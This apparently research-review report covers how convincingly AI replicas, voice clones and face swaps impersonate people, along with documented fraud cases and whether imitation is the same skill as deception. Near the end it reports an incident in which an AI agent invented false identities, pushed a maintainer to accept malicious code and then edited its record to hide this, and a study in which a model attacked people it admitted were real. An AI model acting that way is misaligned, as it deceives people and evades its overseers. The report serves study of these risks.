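Wellyanto and colleagues first measured how well people can tell someone they know from a human imitator. They recruited ten groups of three people who knew each other well, mostly students. In each round, one member was the judge, one was the target, and the third imitated the target. Judges picked the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not distinguishable from guessing.

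If people cannot reliably tell a friend from another friend imitating him, the study's ten minutes of messages about rescuing an elephant may be too little to identify anyone. A replica that fooled people as often would have matched an ordinary human impostor, but under conditions that favour impostors.

The judges were more confident than their results justified. On average, they gave themselves an 80% chance of having chosen correctly, and those who were wrong still gave themselves 72%. Closer friendship did not clearly help the judges, because the impostor was also a friend. The judge in the closest group was wrong in all three rounds, while the judges in the two next-closest groups were right every time.

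The lead author's friends tested the replica in pairs. All 20 were men who had known him for 2 to 13 years. In the first round, one friend was the judge and the other imitated the author. The judge believed the second player was the author himself, but the replica had taken his place. In the last round, each friend separately judged a game between the author and the replica.

The replica beat the imitating friend in 7 of 10 games, and the author beat the replica in 13 of 20, but neither result differs reliably from chance. Ruling out chance by the usual standard would have taken 9 wins for the replica in the first round and 15 for the author in the last. If judges do prefer the author 65% of the time, confirming it would take roughly 90 independent games.

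The drop from 70% to 35% between the rounds is also hard to interpret, partly because the rounds used different topics. By the last round, both friends had already read the replica's messages, and half of them had also spent a round imitating the author, which may have made them think more about how he writes. Both circumstances probably helped the judges. But the author was answering two chats at once, so he may have sounded less like himself than usual, which probably helped the replica.

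#### What gave the replica away

The judges' comments are more informative than the scores, although the judges were explaining decisions they had already made. Five of the seven who chose the replica over the author said its writing style had persuaded them, but many others found the style suspicious. Besides using too many emojis and repeating a greeting, the replica used the author's expressions at the wrong moment. One friend noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" early in a chat, whereas the author usually writes this at the end.

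These mistakes have a common cause. An archive shows clearly that the author uses a certain phrase, but 50 short extracts give a model less information about how rarely he uses it or what prompts him to. A friend who has read his messages for ten years has a better sense of how often he uses it. Human imitators may exaggerate too, but Wellyanto and colleagues did not compare how often human and AI imitators did so.

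The replica was also too agreeable. One judge called his partner incompetent and got no reaction, although the author would have pushed back. Another said the author would have been more proactive. This could be due to the chatbot's training to please users or to the prompt, which told the model to stay on topic. Six participants noticed repetition, although the prompt forbade repeated messages. Others complained of evasive answers and of a final message that replied to everything at once, like a closing paragraph.

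Wellyanto and colleagues found that the replica seldom invented facts, perhaps because the prompt warned against it. But it also seldom mentioned real events that might have convinced a friend, such as the New Orleans bachelor party, even when they were in the archive.

Reply speed did little to reveal the replica. The replica took about 25 seconds to send a message, close to the human median of 26. None of the six participants who later said they had suspected an AI mentioned timing.

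### One scale for different tests

The rates from these experiments cannot be compared directly, because some judges met one partner and others chose between two. Signal detection theory, a standard model of perception, can convert one kind of rate into the other. It assumes that each partner gives the judge an impression of being genuine, and that the strength of this impression varies from chat to chat in a normal distribution. A judge with one partner accepts anyone whose impression is above a certain threshold, while a judge with two chooses whoever makes the stronger impression.

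Under these assumptions, the chance of choosing the real person is

**P(choose the real person) = Φ((z(R) − z(F)) / √2)**

Here R is the share of chats in which judges think the real person is real, and F is the share in which they think the replica is. Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below x, and z is its inverse. For the best replica by Shi and colleagues, R is 0.705 and F is 0.444, so z(R) is 0.54 and z(F) is −0.14. The formula then gives Φ(0.48), so judges would choose the real person in about 68% of games and the replica in the other 32%.

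| Judges | System | Chosen over the human |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers (Jones and Bergen) | GPT-4.5 with a persona, 5 minutes | 73% |
| Strangers (Jones and Bergen) | GPT-5 with a persona, 15 minutes | 59% |
| Experts on the target's work (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | about 20% (estimate) |
| People who know the target (Shi and colleagues) | Best prompted model | about 20% (estimate) |
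| People who know the target (Shi and colleagues) | Best fine-tuned model | about 32% (estimate) |
| Friends (Wellyanto and colleagues) | Prompted model with retrieval | 35% |

On this scale, the best replica in each of the two live tests with people who knew the target would win about one game in three. The two results may agree partly by luck, because with only 20 games, the true rate for the replica by Wellyanto and colleagues could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%.

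Knowing the target explains only part of the large difference between strangers and friends in the table. The machines that strangers judged competed against whichever participant was available, and could use whatever personality sounded most human. A replica has to imitate one particular person while that person is in the other chat. The studies also used different systems. Only Guo and colleagues changed the judges while keeping everything else the same, and their study was the smallest. The direction of the effect of knowing the target is therefore much better established than its size.

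### Few targets and young judges

Shi and colleagues studied 12 targets, and the other two groups studied one each. Some people are probably much easier to imitate than others. A replica of someone who answers everything with "ok" has far fewer chances to fail than a replica of someone known for elaborate jokes. More chats about the same 12 people would make their average more precise, but would help little in predicting how a replica of a 13th would do. For some targets, Shi and colleagues had only 20 chats, from two judges.

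The lead author in the study by Wellyanto and colleagues was also an unusual target, because he built the replica, wrote the autobiography for it, invited friends to judge and then played against it. A stranger making an unauthorised copy would not have the same opportunity to describe him well to the system.

Most judges in these live tests were young, and many worked or studied in technical fields. Shi and colleagues expect replicas to fool the general public more often, because their judges were familiar with AI. This is plausible, since experience with AI predicted accuracy in their study. But in Jones and Bergen's 2026 tests, neither age nor knowledge of language models had a consistent effect. Those judges were strangers, so the result may not apply to people who know the target. For example, a grandmother with little experience of chatbots might still notice that her grandson has stopped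 teasing her.

### A ban on personal questions

Wellyanto and colleagues warned participants that they would lose the round's prize if they asked personal questions unrelated to the topic. The rule keeps the game focused on how closely the replica resembles the person in conversation, but it also stops friends from using their best way to check who they are talking to. Without it, the replica would probably have won fewer games.

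The study by Shi and colleagues had no such ban, and many of its topics were personal. Personal topics did not put replicas at a greater disadvantage. Judges rated the best replica 0.9 points below the real people on personal topics and 1.2 points below them on general ones, and the difference between these two gaps is well within the margin of error. Both the replica and the real people seemed more human on personal topics.

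Discussing a personal topic may not expose a replica because the judge needs to ask a question whose answer they already know, and three minutes of friendly chat about a prepared topic may not produce one. A replica may do well in an intimate conversation and still fail a single question about what the judge and the real person ate together last Thursday.

### Models from 2024

None of the three tests with people who knew the target used a model released after 2024. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with 8 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one with 7 billion. Wellyanto and colleagues used a large model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, but did not fine-tune it. So no replica in these tests combined a leading model with training on the target's messages, although both seemed to help.

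Some of the mistakes judges noticed should be fairly easy to correct. A newer model is likely to follow an instruction against repetition more reliably, summarise less and use more of a long archive. The operator could also write a prompt that encourages disagreement. In Jones and Bergen's study, a better prompt alone doubled GPT-4.5's success with strangers.

Other mistakes depend less on the model. A better model can pick out the New Orleans party from the archive as worth mentioning, but it has no access to a conversation that nobody recorded. The digital twin studies by Peng and colleagues and by Wang, Hunt and colleagues also found that newer models were only slightly better at predicting what sets one person apart from others. A replica using a current model would probably win more than one game in three under the rules of these tests. The improvement could be much smaller with friends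 who can ask about anything they remember.

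## How convincing are copied voices and faces?

The wording of a written replica has to fit the person it imitates. A cloned voice or copied face adds a likeness that does not depend on the wording, so a fraudster can read from a script and still sound like the victim's employer.

Some researchers test cloned voices by asking listeners whether two recordings come from the same person. Others ask whether a recording is human or synthetic. A clone can do well on one test and badly on the other, for example by sounding human but not like the person it copies.

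### The same speaker or a different one

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people in the United States. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without telling them that some of the voices were synthetic. The clips averaged about five seconds. When a real recording was paired with a clone of the speaker's voice, the median listener judged that both clips were of the same person in 83% of cases.

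*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) put the same question to 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 public figures. The listeners accepted a clone as the real person in only 59% of responses.

| Pair of recordings | Heard as one speaker (Barrington and colleagues, median) | Heard as one speaker (Tang and Groh, average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| Real recording and clone | 83% | 59% |
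| Two different people | 11% | 26% |

The second study's listeners also recognised real people less often. Tang and Groh paired recordings from different interviews and podcasts, so the microphone, room and speaker's mood may have differed. When they played two parts of a single recording, listeners judged that both came from the same speaker 91% of the time. Barrington and colleagues recorded all their speakers through one web application, which probably made the clips easier to match.

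A fairer measure is how far a clone gets from a stranger's voice towards the target's own:

**likeness = (clone − different person) / (same person − different person)**

This gives 0.81 for the first study and 0.77 for the second, so a clone covers roughly four-fifths of the distance in both. The comparison is approximate because it mixes medians and averages.

The same figures show that recognizing someone's voice is almost no evidence that they are speaking if an impostor would have a clone of it. Tang and Groh's listeners were about 2.7 times as likely to hear a match between two recordings of one person as between recordings of two people, and Barrington and colleagues' listeners were 9 times as likely. When the comparison is with a clone instead of another person's voice, the ratio falls to about 1.2 in both studies.

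Some voices can be cloned much better than others. For 26% of the clones in Tang and Groh's study, most listeners heard a different person, and for another 16% listeners were evenly split. When the researchers mixed the cloned voices of two people, the share of listeners who heard the first person rose gradually with the amount of that person's voice in the mix, from 24% with almost none to 37% with about half and 50% with nearly all.

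### Human or synthetic

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners to say whether single clips were real or AI-generated. These listeners knew that some voices were fake and had heard examples of both kinds. They correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared voice clones, real recordings and generic synthetic voices, which do not copy anybody. One group of 50 listeners called 41% of the generic voices human, compared with 81% of the real recordings. A second group called 58% of the clones human, compared with 62% of the same recordings. A third group heard all three kinds together and called human 39% of the generic voices, 70% of the clones and 72% of the recordings.

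The small gaps between clones and recordings were not statistically significant, though a separate analysis found that the third group had a very slight ability to tell the two apart. A few individual clones seemed more real than the voices they copied, but on average clones did not sound more human than people. Lavan and colleagues had wondered whether they would, the way some AI-generated faces look more human than photographs of real people.

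Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, used an online game to test many more systems, 138 in all. The 1,768 players heard both real and synthetic speech. They correctly identified 71% of the synthetic clips as synthetic overall, but only 61% of those from commercial services.

The formula that converted one-to-one tests of written replicas into two-way choices can also put these results on one scale. Each result becomes an estimate of how often listeners would pick the synthetic voice when asked which of two voices, one real and one synthetic, is human. Chance is 50%.

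| Study | Synthetic speech | Real voices called real | Synthetic voices called real | Synthetic voice chosen (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, first group | Generic voices | 81% | 41% | 22% |
| Müller and Choong | All 138 systems | 64% | 29% | 26% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 67% | 39% | 30% |
| Müller and Choong | Commercial services | 64% | 39% | 32% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second group | Clones | 62% | 58% | 47% |
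| Lavan and colleagues, third group | Clones | 72% | 70% | 48% |

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies put human accuracy in detecting voice clones between 60% and 80%, so the near-perfect clones of Lavan and colleagues are unusual. The way they prepared the clips probably explains part of the difference. They removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the real recordings and the clones, and each voice read a single sentence from a standard text. They wanted to compare clean examples, but the cleaning may have removed what makes a recording sound human.

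An earlier version of the other clone study supports this explanation. Barrington and colleagues found six clips that all their listeners classified correctly. All six were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations.

Listeners were also better at recognizing synthetic voices in longer clips, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open questions to keep them talking. But in their test of identity, longer clips made listeners more likely to judge that two clips came from the same speaker. A long conversation might help someone notice that a voice is synthetic, but it could also strengthen the impression that it belongs to the person being impersonated.

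### Doubting real voices

Müller and Choong compared their results with those from a 2021 version of the game. Players recognised synthetic speech about as well as before, at 71.2% compared with 72.9%, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people now distrust genuine recordings more. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.

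The fall could have other causes. At least some of the real recordings came from newer collections, so players in the two years did not hear the same voices. The quality of the fakes can also change how people judge real speech. Lavan and colleagues used the same human recordings in their first two experiments, and listeners called 81% of them human when the fakes were generic voices but 62% when the fakes were clones. Better fakes in the 2026 game could have had the same effect on its players, even if they were no more suspicious of telephone calls at home.

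If people respond to public warnings about voice clones by becoming more suspicious of every caller, they will hang up on some fraudsters and also on some relatives who really need help.

### Scam scripts

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether listeners could tell synthetic voices from human ones in scam calls. The researchers wrote four call openings, about a bank account, a tax problem, a lottery and a prize. Two men and two generic synthetic voices delivered them in calm and urgent versions. The 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly.

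Bhatti and colleagues describe this 37.5% accuracy as worse than guessing, but they counted every "unsure" answer as wrong. A listener who answered "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessed at random on the rest would also average 37.5%. Their separate analysis of sensitivity is easier to interpret, and it found that listeners had almost no ability to tell synthetic clips from human ones. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

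Many listeners treated pauses and filler words such as "um" as signs of a human speaker. The researchers had written these into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so their presence did not help to tell the two apart. Listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes averaged only slightly more correct answers than the whole group (6.4 compared with 6.0).

The experiment had only two speakers of each kind. The synthetic voices did not imitate anyone, so the results are better evidence of whether people can recognise a synthetic caller than of whether they would mistake one for their boss. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone would have followed the caller's instructions.

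*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) tested whether the context listeners are given affects how well they detect fakes. Its 47 listeners marked any passages that sounded artificial. Beforehand, some read that attackers were targeting the platform, while others read that they were evaluating a promising technology. Some also saw a label saying that the audio came from a trusted source. Neither the framing nor the label had a clear effect of its own on accuracy, although 47 listeners are too few to rule out a moderate one.

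Listeners in this study also detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance rates, but the scoring may again understate how well they did. Erscoi and Kinnunen divided each recording into slices of a fifth of a second and counted every unmarked synthetic slice as a miss. A listener who marked one odd word in an entirely synthetic recording had noticed the fake but scored close to zero.

### Hearing more than they can use

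Erscoi and Kinnunen also asked listeners to rate how mechanical, expressive and clear each voice sounded. The ratings differed between real and synthetic speech even where listeners had failed to mark the synthetic passages. Listeners evidently heard some difference but did not connect it with the voice being artificial.

*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not improve their judgements. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped only slightly.

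Practice with immediate feedback may help a little more. Müller and Choong's players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. But players could stop at any time, and the better ones may have been more likely to continue. People who receive a fraudulent call also get no such feedback until after they have lost money.

### Voices the listener knows

A mother who has listened to her son for twenty years would probably be harder to fool with a copy of his voice than someone who has heard one five-second clip of him, but there is little direct evidence for this.

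Barrington, Lavan and their colleagues tested listeners with the voices of strangers. Tang and Groh used celebrities' voices and asked listeners to choose the speaker's name from a short list. In 78% of responses, listeners did not pick the right name. The researchers compared responses to familiar and unfamiliar voices mainly to see how well software could predict those responses. That comparison does not show whether people who knew a celebrity's voice were better at rejecting its clone.

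The most relevant experiment is *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*. The researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. They had 47 of these people rate recordings and clones of themselves and their friend for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people who knew none of the speakers did the same. The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings, while the first group rated the clones lower or about the same on most traits. The first group gave better ratings to clones that seemed closer to the original speaker.

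People who know a voice therefore seem to notice errors in a clone that strangers miss. However, the participants rated their impressions and did not have to decide whether a voice was real. A friend who finds a caller slightly less warm than usual might blame the phone line or a bad day.

The researchers suggest that voice generators tend to smooth accents and speaking styles towards what strangers prefer. Digital twins similarly drift towards the typical person. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports experiments with cloned voices in which differences in accent alone could bias decisions about whether voices belonged to the same speaker. A regional accent may therefore be one of the first features a clone loses, and relatives may be quick to notice.

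Familiarity can also make a listener more tolerant of a voice that sounds slightly wrong. Tang and Groh cite earlier research in which people tended to mistake two real recordings of one stranger for two different speakers, but did so less often with voices they knew. A mother who has heard her son with a cold, half asleep and in tears can think of more innocent reasons why he might sound different. Experiments have not yet shown whether this tolerance outweighs the listener's better memory of the voice.

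### Faces and video

Müller and Choong cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, which combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Overall, people correctly classified an average of 55.5% of items as real or fake. The average was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for still images. These averages are uncertain. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* notes, for example, that the audio figure rests on only eight results. The 56 papers also predate the newest video generators.

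Many tests with faces use software-generated portraits of people who do not exist. Barrington and colleagues cite two studies in which participants could not tell such portraits from photographs. Copying a particular person is harder, because the viewer may know what that person looks like when talking or smiling.

Videos of politicians come closer to impersonation, since most viewers know the face and voice. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study by Groh and colleagues in which people told real political speeches from fabricated ones with at least 80% accuracy. That is much better than the average in the meta-analysis. Familiarity may partly explain the difference, although the videos also differed in quality and content.

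*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* reports that viewers in the same research found fabricated speeches harder to recognise when software had generated the voice than when an actor had imitated the politician. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* reports that about 72% of answers were correct for the versions with synthetic voices. An actor can copy a politician's rhythm and favourite phrases but usually still sounds like someone else, so a cloned voice removes one clue that a video is fake.

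These studies used recorded videos, so their results are a poor guide to how often a live face swap would succeed. On a live call, participants could have interrupted or asked questions, and the software would have had to keep up. But flaws may also be easier to miss on a call, because the picture is small and compressed and people expect it to freeze or blur now and then. A viewer who is busy answering a superior may also pay little attention to the edges of a face.

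### Early cases of voice fraud

Reports of fraud with cloned voices go back to at least 2019. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from that year in which the chief executive of a British firm transferred €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary because he believed his manager had asked him to. According to the firm's insurer, software had produced the manager's voice.

The same researchers describe a call in 2020 to a bank manager in Hong Kong. The caller sounded like a company director the manager had spoken to before, and asked him to authorise transfers of $35 million. The manager sent $400,000 before he realised that something was wrong. Knowing the director's voice may have made the request more believable to him.

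The origin of the voice is much clearer in a case from January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, paid a man $150 to make the recording with a commercial cloning service. Most of the recipients knew Biden's voice from television, but they had no reason to expect him to call, and they could not ask a recording any questions.

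### The Arup video call

In early 2024, fraudsters used copied faces as well as voices against Arup, a British engineering firm. According to the Hong Kong police, an employee in the firm's Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee at first suspected fraud, but joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. After the call, the employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

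The fraudsters had copied people the employee would expect to see in a meeting about company money. Seeing several familiar colleagues probably also helped convince the employee, because each one seemed to confirm that the others were genuine.

There is better evidence of AI use in the Arup case than in most frauds, because both the police and the company said that the voices and images were fake. But the call may not have been fully live. The police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video from existing footage, and journalists reported that the people on screen mainly gave instructions and hardly interacted with the employee. If so, the case shows that prepared video can deceive someone on a call, but not that a copied face can hold a conversation.

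### Messages from senior US officials

In May 2025, the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the recipients were current or former officials, or people who knew them. The senders tried to win the recipient's trust and then sent a link that would supposedly move the conversation to another messaging service but could give the senders access to the recipient's accounts. In a second alert in December 2025, the FBI said the activity went back to 2023 and had also reached officials' relatives and acquaintances.

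The fraudsters copied the officials' names and voices and wrote to people who could plausibly expect to hear from someone of that rank. A short voice message suits this purpose because the recipient hears the copied voice but cannot interrupt. The sender can then continue in writing and avoid a live conversation, where an impersonator is most likely to make a mistake.

The FBI stated as fact that AI had generated the voice messages, but its public alerts did not explain how investigators had established this. The FBI's claim is more reliable than a victim's guess, though outsiders cannot check it.

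### Calls from a relative in trouble

In a family-emergency call, a parent or grandparent hears what sounds like a relative, often in tears, saying there has been an accident or an arrest. The supposed relative needs to speak for only a few seconds before someone posing as a lawyer or police officer takes over and asks for money.

Erscoi and Kinnunen cite a press report of a woman who lost $15,000 after a call in what she took to be her daughter's voice. The report attributes the voice to AI, as many accounts of such calls do, but this is usually an assumption. Victims seldom have a recording, and they often conclude that the voice was cloned because it sounded right. Fraudsters made the same calls with human accomplices long before cloning became cheap. A frightened parent can mistake a sobbing stranger on a poor line for her own child, especially if the caller says "Mum" and waits for her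 to supply a name.

The parent is not expecting the call, but she knows that accidents happen and that a child in trouble would ring her. The supposed lawyer's deadline also gives her a reason to act before speaking to anyone else.

### What the likeness has to do

A copied voice or face has much less to do in these frauds than a written replica had in the experiments with friends. It doesn't have to sustain a ten-minute conversation or know which jokes the person being copied would make. The Arup employee saw copies of colleagues give instructions, the officials' contacts heard a short message, and in a family-emergency call the supposed relative soon hands over to somebody else. A few seconds of likeness can be enough when authority, secrecy and urgency give the victim reasons to comply without checking.

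The likeness seems to matter most when it removes a doubt the victim already has. The Arup employee distrusted the first message and might have ignored a second one, but seeing familiar faces appeared to convince the employee that the message came from colleagues. In terms of the judge's formula, the employee treated those faces as strong evidence that the request was genuine, although an impostor with the right software could show them almost as easily as the real colleagues could.

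A victim is also less able to detect a copied voice than a listener in an experiment. Barrington and colleagues point out that their participants gave the voices their full attention, which people on a real call may not. Someone who believes her daughter is in a police cell will think about how to get her out rather than whether the voice sounds natural.

Successful frauds alone are not enough to estimate how often such attempts succeed, because companies and newspapers report the call that cost $25 million, but a person who hangs up on a strange voice may never mention it. Some failed attempts do become known. In 2024, a Ferrari executive asked a caller posing as the chief executive a question the caller could not answer.

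### Reported losses

The FBI puts losses from AI-related scams in 2025 at more than $893 million. This figure includes scams in which nobody imitated a particular person. It also counts only reported losses, and many victims say nothing because they are ashamed or do not expect to get their money back.

The total also depends on whether anyone recognised that AI was involved. A victim who never suspects that a voice was synthetic will not report the scam as AI-related, while one who heard a human accomplice may mistakenly report a clone. Reported losses are large, but the figure does not show how much of the money fraudsters would have obtained without copied voices and faces.

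## Is skill at imitation the same as skill at deception?

The likeness was only part of why the frauds with copied voices worked. If imitation and deception are the same skill, a replica that sounds more like its target will also be better at getting people to believe and do things. If they are separate skills, a system that imitates no specific person may still deceive people very well.

### With or without intention

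To deceive people is to cause false beliefs in them, to some end. Definitions differ over what counts as an end.

Philosophers usually hold that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false that you do not believe yourself. On this view, a friend who misremembers a train time and passes it on has caused a false belief but has not deceived anyone.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) adapts this definition to AI systems. It treats an outcome as intended if the system would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome been certain anyway. Suppose a replica tells a judge that it has been ill, because a sympathetic judge asks fewer questions. If the judge already believed this, the replica would have no reason to say it, so the replica intended to cause the belief.

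Behavioural definitions count a signal as deceptive if it regularly misleads others and the sender benefits, whether or not the sender intends to mislead. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, so males try to mate with the flowers and carry their pollen away. Biologists call this deception, although orchids have no intentions.

The definition that requires intention is hard to apply to a language model because it depends on what the model believes and aims at. The behavioural definition is easier to apply but very broad. For example, a replica might confirm a judge's false memory only because training on human approval made it more likely to agree. This can count as deception under the behavioural definition, but probably not under the one that requires intention.

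### Disclosed replicas, fraudulent operators and unprompted false identities

A widow who has been told that she is talking to an AI replica of her husband won't mistake it for him, however good the likeness is. But she can still come to believe false things about him. If the replica describes a made-up holiday from before they met, she may believe it, and a closer likeness may make her more willing to.

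When an operator uses a replica to deceive, both definitions give the same answer. The operator intends to create a false belief, and the replica is the means, as a forged letter would be. Fraud is the obvious example. A milder one is a manager who lets a replica answer her e-mail under her name without telling anyone. Even if every sentence it sends is accurate, her colleagues wrongly believe that she has read their messages.

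A system may also adopt a false identity that nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, disclosed such a case in August 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) created several false online identities during a cybersecurity exercise and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

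Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. These figures do not show how often a model would pose as someone else in ordinary use, because they include actions that involved no false identity and the test conditions differed from those of public use.

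The agent made up its identities, so it was deceiving without copying a real person. The software maintainer therefore had no memory of an original to compare its messages with.

### The argument for a single skill

A convincing imitator and a liar both need to know what another person believes. The imitator has to fit the judge's picture of the target, and someone who wants to hide where they were last night has to know what the other person has already heard about it. If both tasks depend on a model of another person's beliefs, anything that improves this model should improve performance at both.

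An undisclosed replica that passes as its target has already caused one false belief, that the target is present. If the operator intended this, the pass rate directly measures how often that kind of deception succeeded. It is an open question whether a system that is good at causing this belief is also good at causing others, such as the belief that a daughter needs bail money tonight.

The two parts can be separated in a formula for the chance that a judge does what a fraudulent message asks:

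**P(acts) = P(accepts identity) × P(acts | accepts identity) + P(doubts identity) × P(acts | doubts identity)**

A closer likeness mainly makes the judge more likely to accept the identity, and persuasiveness mainly makes the judge more likely to act after accepting it. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Likeness and story | Accepts identity | Acts if they accept it | Acts if they doubt it | Acts overall |
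|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor likeness, weak story | 40% | 10% | 1% | 4.6% |
| Close likeness, weak story | 80% | 10% | 1% | 8.2% |
| Poor likeness, strong story | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |
| Close likeness, strong story | 80% | 50% | 5% | 41% |

A poor likeness with a strong story does better here than a close likeness with a weak one. The closer likeness adds 3.6 percentage points when the story is weak and 18 when it is strong, so a fraudster gains most from having both skills, even if they are separate. If imitation and deception were a single skill, systems that raised the first percentage would also tend to raise the second.

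### Copying without a goal, deceiving without a likeness

Fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the target's real replies, regardless of what a reader will believe. The resulting replica may convince a judge that it is the target, but only as a by-product of copying, much as a tape recording might convince someone in the next room.

A defender of the single-skill argument can answer that people adapt their messages to each friend, so to predict those messages well, a model may have to learn what each friend knows and expects. This is plausible, but the replica experiments did not test whether models learn this.

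The orchid is a more serious difficulty, because it misleads wasps without modelling anything about them. Selection favoured flowers that wasps mistook for mates. Training could similarly favour chatbot replies that people accept, whether or not the chatbot represents what those people believe. Knowing another person's beliefs may therefore be very useful for imitation and deception without being necessary for either.

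A more faithful replica can even be less useful for fraud. If a fraudster told an exact replica of an honest woman to ask her brother for money on a false pretext, it would refuse, because she would. The fraudster wants a replica that writes like her but will lie when asking for money.

The human accomplices in family-emergency calls show that deception can also succeed with a poor likeness. A good likeness can also fail to deceive. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* quotes a man who got a call asking for a credit card number to pay for petrol, in a voice he was sure was his wife's. His wife was at home with him, and she drives an electric car. He had no recording, so nobody can say whether software made the voice. But if his account is accurate, the call failed despite an almost perfect likeness because the caller didn't know those two facts.

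### Is the system only playing a role?

In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character, without crediting it with human intentions. On their account, the chatbot continues the conversation as that character plausibly would, and need not settle fully on one version of the character.

Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model can answer the questions without having chosen an object. If a user regenerates the final reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. The same could happen with a replica's invented holiday.

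On this account, a model can say something false in several ways. It may make something up, repeat a fact that has become outdated since its training text was written, or play a character who lies. In the last case, the lie belongs to the character. A replica that writes "I'm Paul" would be speaking accurately for the character it plays, as an actor does on stage.

The comparison with an actor leaves out the audience. People in a theatre know they are watching a play, but Nadia, in the earlier example, thought she was writing to her old flatmate. Shanahan and colleagues accept this point, observing that someone who has sent real money to a real bank account will find little comfort in learning that the system was playing a part. The role-play account is therefore about who intended the deception, and does not reduce the harm.

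#### Whether a model has beliefs to hide

One reply is that a model can play a role and still have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote a standard from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman. Under this standard, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder then tested how well attributing beliefs to a model predicts its actions.

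They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which one player hides a secret role. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs. Some questions asked for a probability, for example that a certain player was the werewolf. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out. From some of the answers, the researchers estimated a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They then used z to predict the remaining answers. For yes-or-no decisions, the prediction was

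**log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z**

with a and b fitted to each question. If a model's answers had nothing to do with one another, no single number could predict them. In the most capable models, the predictions put held-out answers in the right order in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

This provides evidence that the intention-based definition can use. If a model's decisions imply that it gives a claim a 5% probability, and it tells someone the claim is true, there is reason to call the statement insincere. But the test covered beliefs about patients, players and experiments. It did not measure what the models believed about another person's beliefs, which the single-skill argument requires.

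Smolin and Wilder also ask whether these beliefs belong to the underlying model, to the model in one particular conversation, or to the character it is playing. They found that a model's beliefs shifted noticeably as it reasoned about a case, so its beliefs in one conversation can differ from its beliefs in general.

Whether a replica is lying under the philosophers' definition depends on an unsettled question, whether its beliefs belong to the character or to the model. If they belong to the character, Paul's replica believes it is Paul and is not lying when it says so. If they belong to the model in that conversation, which has an instruction to pose as Paul in its prompt, the same sentence may be a lie.

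#### Whether the model took the people for fiction

AISI's false identities offer a way to test at least the simplest form of the role-play account. If the agent deceived people only because it thought they were part of an exercise, it should have stopped once it recognised that they were real. In its first report, AISI could not say to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

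Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

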